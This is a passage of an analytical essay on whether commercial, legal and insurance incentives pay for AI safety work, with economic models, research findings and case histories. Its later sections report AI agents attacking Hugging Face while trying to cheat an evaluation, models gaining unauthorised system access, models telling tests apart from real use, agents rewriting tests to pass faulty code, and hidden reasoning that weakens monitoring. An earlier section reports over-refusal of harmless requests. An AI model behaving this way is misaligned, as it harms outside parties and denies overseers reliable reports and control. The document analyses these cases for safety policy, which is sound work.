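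InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reports a more commercial motive, saying that OpenAI made the change to address complaints about toxic language and misinformation. Those complaints may have influenced the decision to make InstructGPT the default. But OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that customers had been able to try these models for more than a year by then, which suggests a slow research project more than a reaction to bad publicity. OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications and offered content filters, which were cheaper ways to protect itself from embarrassment.

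In the same announcement, OpenAI describes InstructGPT as the first use of its alignment research in a product and warns that techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about are "less likely to be adopted in practice". Ouyang and colleagues make the same point about an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses through alignment. So even researchers who wanted safer AI for its own sake expected companies to adopt only methods that reduced performance very little.

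Anthropic published a second method in December 2022, before it had released a chatbot to the public. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using a short list of written principles. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the reward signal, while people still judged helpfulness.

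The paper gives four reasons for developing the method: to use AI to help supervise other AI, to stop the assistant from dodging questions, to make its rules easier to read, and to change those rules without collecting new human judgements. All four have some commercial value, especially the second. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

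Human raters compared versions of the models 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. They judged the new models significantly more harmless than those trained on human judgements of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report the results as Elo scores, as used in chess, so there is no single percentage to compare with InstructGPT's 85%. They had told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method.

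Researchers' own concern about safety best explains why these methods existed in 2022. The researchers had worked on alignment for years and wrote about supervising systems far more capable than anything then on sale, a problem no customer had asked them to solve. Usefulness better explains why companies adopted the methods so widely, and fear of scandal probably had more influence on what the models were later trained to refuse. However, the papers give the researchers' reasons, and the managers who paid for the work may have had others.

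Alignment training also moves a model towards whatever its raters reward. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, even if those people do not want this. In 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval, and the model's responses became flattering.

### What incident databases show

Several databases collect news reports of AI failures, so researchers can look beyond the famous cases. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied 9,705 entries from three such databases, using one article per entry. They used a language model to extract the responses reported in each article, then sorted 6,893 entries into categories. The model found no response in another 2,803 entries (29%), though some of these did not describe an AI incident.

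Legal or regulatory action, including private lawsuits, appeared in 34% to 45% of the sorted entries, depending on the database. Restrictions on the system or its use appeared in 20% to 25%, and payments or limits on sales in 13% to 16%. In many cases, therefore, courts and regulators, rather than commercial pressure, may explain the safety changes. But newspapers report lawsuits more readily than software repairs, so the true share of legal responses is probably lower.

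The categories are reasonably reliable, since two people who labelled 300 entries agreed with the model more than with each other. But Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies did what they announced, or why. After errors in its AI-written stories, for example, the technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

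*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports from one of these databases. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 incidents, as responses from the companies responsible. Only five of these were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest were mostly comments given to journalists or reactions from victims and politicians.

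Companies that had both built and run the system accounted for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues also found no response from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language model, which fits the pattern of the deployer being blamed rather than the developer. They tentatively suggest, from very few cases, that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft opened an official inquiry after harming an organisation, but responded to Tay's posts with a blog post.

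Richards and colleagues consider even the official statements superficial, because they contained promises to learn but no explanation of what would change. This judgment is too harsh on Google, which published a much fuller account of the Gemini failure within days and kept the feature off for six months. A database that records only the first statement can easily miss a more important response that follows.

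### Share prices after AI failures

If AI failures reduce a company's value, its managers have a financial reason to prevent them. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) measured unusual share price movements around 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, as Armour and colleagues did for British financial penalties. It found that the failures reduced the companies' value.

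*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21% at five American firms, more than twice the fall in Alphabet's shares after the Bard advertisement. With only five firms, one that was already in trouble could account for much of the average.

The studies of AI failures may overstate share-price losses for reasons similar to those found in research on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks often hit several companies at once and make share prices more volatile, so chance movements can look like a reaction. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant loss across the market as a whole. Even a real loss shows only that a company had a motive to improve, and Alphabet's shareholders may have wanted faster releases more than safer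 ones.

### Employees and court documents

Employees can describe motives that a company's announcements leave out. The New York Times interviews with OpenAI employees about GPT-4o's flattery of users are the best example. Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. But unhappy employees are more likely to speak out, and safety staff see more of the arguments they lose than of the reasons behind other decisions.

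Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal documents. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports on evidence unsealed in September 2026, in which OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Staff therefore foresaw harm to outsiders, but the evidence does not show that this knowledge changed a product.

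In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. If this is true, OpenAI protected people best where customers could see the results, as one would expect if its motive were commercial. But researchers also remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

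A memo in which a company weighed the cost of a safeguard against lost sales would be better evidence of motive than any of this. OpenAI's 2025 memo on raising daily use comes close, but its target concerns growth, not the cost of a particular safeguard.

### Biases in the evidence

Two biases make commercial pressure look more effective than it is. Companies often have a feature nearly ready when a scandal breaks and announce it as though it were a response, as Character.AI may have done on the day Garcia sued. Journalists and researchers also remember incidents that led to a change better than those that didn't.

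In an invented example, 100 chatbot failures become public. Twenty cause a safety change, ten are followed by a feature that the company had already planned, and 70 lead to no visible change. If later accounts cover all 30 failures in the first two groups but only ten of the other 70, then 30 of the 40 covered failures, or 75%, will seem to have caused a change, when only 20% of all the failures did.

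Unannounced changes create the opposite bias. A developer may retrain a model after a private complaint, or delay a launch because a test went badly, without telling anyone. Some of the 70 failures in the example may have led to changes like these. There is even less evidence when a developer acts because it fears a scandal that then never happens.

These biases probably lead people to give public scandals too much credit for safety changes, since companies want to be seen responding and reporters look for a response. Business customers probably get too little credit, because they can make demands in confidential negotiations and a supplier has no reason to advertise a fault that a customer found.

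## An economic model of who pays for safety

Business customers negotiate with developers mostly in private, so public records can't show how much safety their money buys. Economists can instead model how much a company that cares only about profit would spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does this for one developer that sells an AI model to several competing deployers. Tsoy proves the results mathematically from stated assumptions but did not test them against market data.

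### The four stages

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the damage to its reputation or pays the penalty, and the developer loses nothing directly. Events then happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on. This makes the model safer for every deployer.
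2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer, and the two divide the gain from their deal.
3. Each deployer decides how much further safety training to buy, which improves only its own product.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Every company looks ahead to the later stages, so the developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. A safer model saves the deployers money, and the developer can claim part of that saving through its fee.

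### The formula for accident costs

A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b / (effective safety data)^β

where effective safety data = k + n^ρ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no training prevents |
| b | Extra cost per unit at the model's initial level of safety |
| β | How quickly more data reduces accidents |
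| k | The deployer's own safety data |
| n | The developer's safety data, counting the model's initial safety as 1 |
| ρ | How well the developer's data transfers to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | What a unit of safety data costs the deployer |
| A | Profit a deployer loses for each $1 rise in its cost per unit |
| φ | The developer's bargaining power, or its share of the gain from a deal |

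A deployer keeps adding data until the next unit costs as much as the accidents it prevents. That gives a target for effective safety data:

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The target is higher when accidents are expensive (b) or profits are sensitive to cost (A), and lower when data is expensive (λ). The deployer buys the difference if the developer's contribution, n^ρ, falls short of the target, and otherwise buys nothing.

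### Ten deployers

In an invented example, a batch of safety data costs each of ten deployers $4,000 and costs the developer $1,000. β is 1, and each deployer would lose $10 million (b times A) to preventable accidents at the initial level of safety. Each deployer's target is the square root of 10,000,000/4,000, which is 50 batches. The fiftieth batch prevents about $4,080 of losses, which is more than its $4,000 price, but the fifty-first would prevent only about $3,920.

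Let ρ be 0.5, so 100 of the developer's batches are worth 10 of a deployer's own. Let φ also be 0.5, and suppose deployers pay a fixed subscription. The table compares what the developer chooses for itself with what it would choose if all the companies coordinated. The deployers' target is still 50.

| | Developer decides for itself | Companies coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's batches | 100 | 400 |
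| Their worth to each deployer | 10 | 20 |
| Batches each deployer buys | 40 | 30 |
| Effective safety data | 50 | 50 |
| Developer's spending | About $0.1 million | About $0.4 million |
| Deployers' combined spending | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |

Going from 100 batches to 400 would cost the developer $300,000 and save the deployers $400,000. But the developer would recover only half of that saving in fees, or $200,000, so it stops at 100.

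As long as deployers are still investing, the developer invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the coordinated level, which here is 0.5², or one quarter. If its data transferred better, with ρ at 0.8, the fraction would fall to about 3%, so the developer falls furthest short when its work would be most useful to everyone else.

Users are no less safe as a result, because the deployers make up the difference. But $100,000 is wasted, because ten companies separately pay for work the developer could have done more cheaply.

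### When deployers invest nothing

The outcome changes if the developer serves enough deployers. Suppose it serves 100, in a market large enough that each still has a target of 50. The developer buys about 3,970 batches, worth 63 to each deployer. That is above the deployers' target, so they buy none, and the developer alone determines how safe the products are, as it does in this example whenever there are more than 50 deployers.

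The developer's bargaining power now affects users too. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase effective safety data from 63 to about 74. With ten deployers, the same change would raise the developer's investment from 100 batches to 256 but leave effective safety data at 50.

Large developers have thousands of business customers, many of which cannot train a model, so the second case is probably closer to reality for faults that appear in every product. For a fault that concerns one bank's documents, the developer's data transfers poorly and the bank has to do most of the work to fix the fault.

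### Two effects of competition

An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the agencies as a group gain nothing when customers switch between them. Competing deployers therefore usually invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. If the ten deployers sold moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), their combined profit would be highest with a target of 25 batches, half what each deployer chooses.

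But competition also lowers prices and leaves each deployer with fewer sales from which to recover the cost of safety training. In Tsoy's formula, other things equal, the ten deployers' target falls by 43% as their products go from unrelated to 90% alike, then rises by less than half a percent as the products become almost identical. Going from two deployers to ten, with moderately similar products, cuts the target by a third. So competition makes deployers spend more than they would jointly choose, but usually less than they would with fewer or less similar rivals.

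The kind of fee also matters, and many business customers pay by use. If the deployers in the model paid this way, a higher price would lead them to sell less, and the developer would gain only about 81 cents for every dollar of profit the deployers gave up. The developer would then buy 66 batches instead of 100.

### A minimum standard that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying result using a model with one developer and one deployer. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more revenue, the two companies agree in advance how to split that revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

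Suppose revenue equals the level of safety, and the developer and deployer split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.5. Now a law requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 anyway. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the deployer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and one just above 0.375 could reduce safety by almost a quarter.

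A stricter law that covers both companies works much better. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 in the final product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without a law, both companies would still like to agree to these levels, but each would gain by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

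In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never backfires by reducing investment, though a very strict one may make AI too unprofitable to use. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiation probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' developer settles its share before investing and keeps it even if it then does nothing, whereas Tsoy's developer negotiates after investing, so a less safe AI model earns a lower fee. Laufer and colleagues' setup describes a customer locked into a long contract, while a customer that can renegotiate whenever a new AI model comes out is closer to Tsoy's.

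### Contracts and cases that fit

Standard contracts for AI models fit Tsoy's main assumption well, since they leave the customer to pay for false or harmful answers. They fit the bargaining stage less well, because only large customers can negotiate, while small ones take the listed price. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, customers pay published rates unless the parties agree otherwise, and the company can change those rates on 30 days' notice. A developer could still list a safer model at a higher price, but only if customers could tell that it was safer, which Tsoy assumes they always can.

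The Air Canada case closely resembles the travel agency example, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay. However, the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not show whether an outside developer had supplied it. The Chevrolet dealer is a better match because its chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and the dealer suffered the embarrassment.

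Under a copyright indemnity, the developer pays, contrary to the model's assumption. Tsoy covers this case in an extension where the developer is liable for some accidents and bargains with each deployer over both the fee and the deployer's safety work. Microsoft's copyright indemnity works much like this, because it covers customers only if they run filters and test their products.

In that extension, moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the developer raises its fees to match. Increasing the companies' total liability makes products safer unless it cuts profits too far. If this is right, it matters little whether courts hold the airline or its supplier liable, as long as one of them pays.

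*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the more traditional view that who bears the loss determines who invests in preventing it, so a party that could reduce the harm but doesn't bear the loss will do too little. Tsoy's result depends on fees adjusting freely and fully. That is unlikely for a small company on a standard contract, so the traditional view is the safer guide in that case.

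The model fits worst where one company both develops and deploys an AI system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and xAI with Grok. A scandal harms these companies directly, and the families who sued over deaths named OpenAI itself as a defendant. European law may also weaken the assumption that developers escape liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components.

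### Limits of the model

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where Trout expects insurance to help most. The formula assumes that accidents become steadily rarer with more data. This is reasonable for rude or mistaken answers, but nobody can estimate how quickly the risk falls for a disaster that has never happened.

The deployers in the model are also identical, though a hospital and a shoe shop would lose very different amounts from the same false answer. Tsoy shows that when costs differ, the results are similar but harder to interpret.

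Tsoy's model has only one developer. Tsoy argues that adding others would lower fees without changing investment, provided that deployers found it costly to switch. But the analysis leaves out the race to release new AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

Tsoy assumes that companies have already chosen their preferred balance between safety and usefulness and that more safety data only helps them reach it, so extra data never makes the AI model less useful. Real training can miss that balance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models in the early and middle phases of safety training refused about 10% of ordinary requests because they applied what they had learned about harmful requests to similar harmless ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a "safety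 tax", the reasoning ability a model loses through safety training, and proposes a training method meant to avoid it. Where such losses remain, a deployer would stop short of Tsoy's target to avoid annoying its customers.

The formula also includes only the harm that companies pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. If the ten deployers in the earlier example paid for only a quarter of the damage their products caused, they would still aim for 50 batches each, but they would aim for 100 if they had to pay for all of it.

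## Safety methods that customers, courts and insurers reward weakly

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, but much safety research aims to prevent them. Researchers test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, check it for hidden goals, and sometimes advise their employer to hold back its release. A bank that buys a customer service chatbot would notice almost no benefit from this work.

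The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two market failures, competition from less cautious rivals and harm to outsiders, that help to explain the weak demand. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Buyers have the same difficulty, since nobody can show them the disasters that a test prevented, and a supplier that skipped the test may look just as safe for years.

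### What companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies publish a lot on such dangers, more than they would if only customers' demands mattered. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. When a paper's authors came from several institutions, they divided the credit among them.

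Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly of models not yet released. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI and found them in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
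|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and cheating | 6 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but almost seven times as many on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't customers. The companies published nearly as many as the universities on accuracy, which customers often complain about. Customer demand doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, since hospitals and banks also pay for AI, and the companies wrote little about either.

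Strauss and colleagues blame two influences. Companies have reason not to publicise faults in products they are selling, and many of their researchers worry more about a future catastrophe than about today's users. This worry isn't commercial, and it may be why companies study alignment so much. But alignment research also makes products more useful, as it did with InstructGPT.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and published papers are a poor measure of what a company spends. The data also end a month before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which led companies to take at least one of these subjects more seriously. Strauss and colleagues wanted outside researchers to have data on how people use AI products, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page now links to a dataset meant for that research.

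### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. After an attack, investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped, and even if they did, the victims could not recover more than the developer owned. Most businesses have no reason to pay for the tests, and a biology company may prefer a supplier with looser filters, because strict ones also block legitimate research.

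Developers run the tests anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic introduced such safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Announcing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the safeguards' cost to the company as reasonable.

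According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported meeting the goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. No customer appears to have asked for this. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These laws and the company's own convictions explain the work better than sales do.

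Support is weaker for slow, expensive tests. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, developers have released stronger models, so commercial buyers seem unlikely to pay for the results.

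### Tests for deception and hidden goals

Testers can put a model in a situation where lying, cheating or sabotage would help it complete a task, and see what it does. Customers have some reason to want these tests, since an agent that conceals its mistakes will cost them money, but they have much less reason to pay for tests that look for rare behaviour.

Suppose a model sabotages one task in a million. A company that tries it on 10,000 tasks before buying has about a 1% chance of seeing any sabotage. If the model carries out 100 million tasks a day across all its customers, it will sabotage about 100 a day. Most customers will never be affected, and those who are may mistake the damage for an ordinary bug.

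Running more tests helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer that spends heavily on removing hidden goals then gets the same score as one whose model behaves well only when it detects a test. Buyers can't tell which model is trustworthy, so they have no reason to pay more for it.

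### Research into models' internal workings

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is computing, instead of judging it only by what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method from Anthropic researchers, whom the company pays partly to examine models before release. One copy of a model turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a short description in words. A second copy estimates the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate estimates, so the description has to carry information about those numbers.

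The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers used other means to check the method's findings. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method uncovered cases that a buyer reading the model's answers would miss, in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its answers did not mention this.

Customers may value a monitor built on interpretability research, but few would pay for the years of basic research behind it. Anthropic gave that basic research somewhat less priority over the year to December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully, but now puts more weight on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

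Lindsey's reasons are about safety. Anthropic needs to explain past misbehaviour by its models, including attacks on real computer systems, and to catch more of it during training and use. Its newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into words was working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it, but not well enough to make those monitors the main defence.

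Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. The older approach may have been too hard, since two rival teams reached similar conclusions. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, because both teams work for companies that release several models in 18 months and can use quick results in each. Whatever the cause, fewer people at the two companies now work on research that would be useful only later.

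### Publishing research that rivals can use

A safety method protects more people if every developer can use it, but rivals that copy it don't share the cost of the research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nonetheless released their training code and working versions for popular open models.

Companies also publish because good papers attract researchers and help set the standards by which governments judge the industry. Strauss and colleagues found that other researchers cited safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more often than those from any of the six universities. Anthropic says its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months.

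This openness appears to be shrinking. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that the company may have been holding work back for competitive reasons. Their figures cover all research on generative AI, so they don't show that safety papers declined most. A company may also find it hard to publish a safety method without revealing commercial secrets about how its model works.

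### Outside audits

Outside audits guard against developers overlooking or downplaying their own mistakes, and honest audits would be useful to customers, investors and insurers. Many business customers already insist on an accountant's report about a supplier's data security, because a leak would expose their own records. But an audit of whether a model might deceive its makers addresses a danger that customers share with everyone else, so each customer can hope that someone else will demand it.

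The developer therefore tends to choose the auditor and set the terms. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the review was fairly light and that they based it solely on the company's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text.

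To its credit, Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), they questioned some of the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the client can veto a review may write a milder one. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.

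Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, with few or no deletions from the text they see. The company said at the time that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running trials. No customer, court or insurer is known to have required one.

### Delaying a release

Holding a model back can prevent harm of any kind, including kinds that nobody has thought to test for. It also costs a developer more than any other method. In a hypothetical example, a month's delay loses a developer $500 million in sales, and testing during that month halves a 1% risk of an accident causing $200 billion of damage. The delay prevents $1 billion of expected damage. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves it only $100 million in expected payments, so it releases the model on time.

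Competition makes it harder for a developer to hold back a dangerous model. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous one, an accident may happen anyway, so even society gains less from one developer's restraint.

According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

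Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing one of the levels would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the levels turned out to be ambiguous, and it was often unsure whether a model had reached one. Second, governments had become more interested in economic growth and competitiveness than in AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic said that rewriting the requirements to make them easy to meet would have gone against their purpose.

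Anthropic was more direct about its rivals in other statements. It blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition may matter to Anthropic because it believes that pausing alone would leave the world no safer, or because it fears losing customers. Its statements fit both reasons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that the Wall Street Journal oversimplified, but was not wrong, when it blamed competitive pressure. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding.

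The critics have a point about timing, because a promise to pause matters only once pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise before its models reached the levels where the hardest requirements would have applied. In its place, the company now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, issues a risk report every three to six months, and separates what it will do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Outsiders now get more information than before, but none of these measures stops a release.

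Anthropic can still delay a model when it chooses. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic with a list of decisions that he called very costly commercially. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes delaying the Mythos model, strict filters on biology, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but suspects that other considerations forced several of the decisions. If Amodei is right, the company paid for safety that its customers did not want to buy. Such decisions also depend on the people in charge, which the old commitment was supposed to avoid.

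### When an agent's misbehaviour costs its customer money

There is, however, a good argument that agents give customers stronger reasons to reward these methods. A chatbot that tends to cheat may do its user little harm, but an agent with the same tendency can rewrite a test so that faulty code passes, leaving the customer to pay for repairs. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a job may expose its owner to a lawsuit, especially as suppliers' contracts make the customer responsible for what agents do. Obedience, honesty about failure and respect for limits, once the concerns of alignment researchers, are becoming ordinary measures of quality, and a developer that ignores them should lose sales.

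Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, announced in September 2026 that it had found a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating by models, and had built detectors that look for it while a model works. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is partly an advertisement, but the company probably wouldn't have developed the detectors unless it expected somebody to pay for them. Research that once had no obvious customer has found a market, and the same detectors could one day expose a more dangerous model.

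One test of the argument is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Goodfire describes as an attempt to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The attack came from the same fault that annoys customers when their agents fake test results, since its aim was neither money nor secrets.

The same month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test setup connected the models to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Both sets of tests ran with safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, to the models reasoning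 their way to convenient conclusions, and to their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic announced changes within about a month and planned an independent review with METR. Its *Alignment* page lists a further report on unintended actions, published in October. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. This suggests that developers do work on such faults once they cause visible trouble.

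This is weaker evidence that customers were the reason. The victims were outsiders, and governments and journalists were watching closely. California later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also says it had described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so customers could have read about them, and there is no sign that many stopped buying. Commercial and safety aims do seem to converge for faults that disrupt a customer's work, but in 2026 it took attacks on other people's computers to make these faults urgent.

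### Behaviour that customers can't see

Some of the newer models may have behaved better in the UK institute's replay only because they recognised the test, since they also said more often that they were being tested. Customers can't tell whether this explains the improvement, because they see a model's work but seldom the reasoning behind it.

A developer can be rewarded with fewer complaints even when its agent has only become better at hiding its cheating. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of its tasks and customers catch half of the cases, so they complain about 5% of tasks. Complaints would fall to 2.5% of tasks if the agent cheated half as often and customers still caught half of the cases. They would fall by the same amount if it cheated as often as before but customers caught only a quarter of the cases. Training that penalises only the cheating it detects can produce the second result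 without the developer intending it, and the sales figures would look equally good.

Published assessments suggest that concealment of this sort may be getting harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that the models are hiding anything, but developers lose a means of supervision. Customers who get the right answer have no reason to object or cancel their contracts, and those who pay for every word the model writes may prefer less written reasoning.

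These rewards fall furthest short for safety work on models that don't exist yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged in November that most current models were fairly well aligned, but was still very worried about future ones. A business choosing a supplier this year can reasonably act on the first judgement and ignore the second. If it paid extra for research on systems far more capable than today's, its competitors would get the same protection for free.

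Work that customers pay for may still help with those systems. Monitors built to catch a cheating coding agent could later catch more ambitious deception, and developers gain practice by investigating small failures. How much this helps depends on whether the methods keep working as models improve. Lindsey's team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Customers whose tasks fall within those contexts would have no reason to complain.
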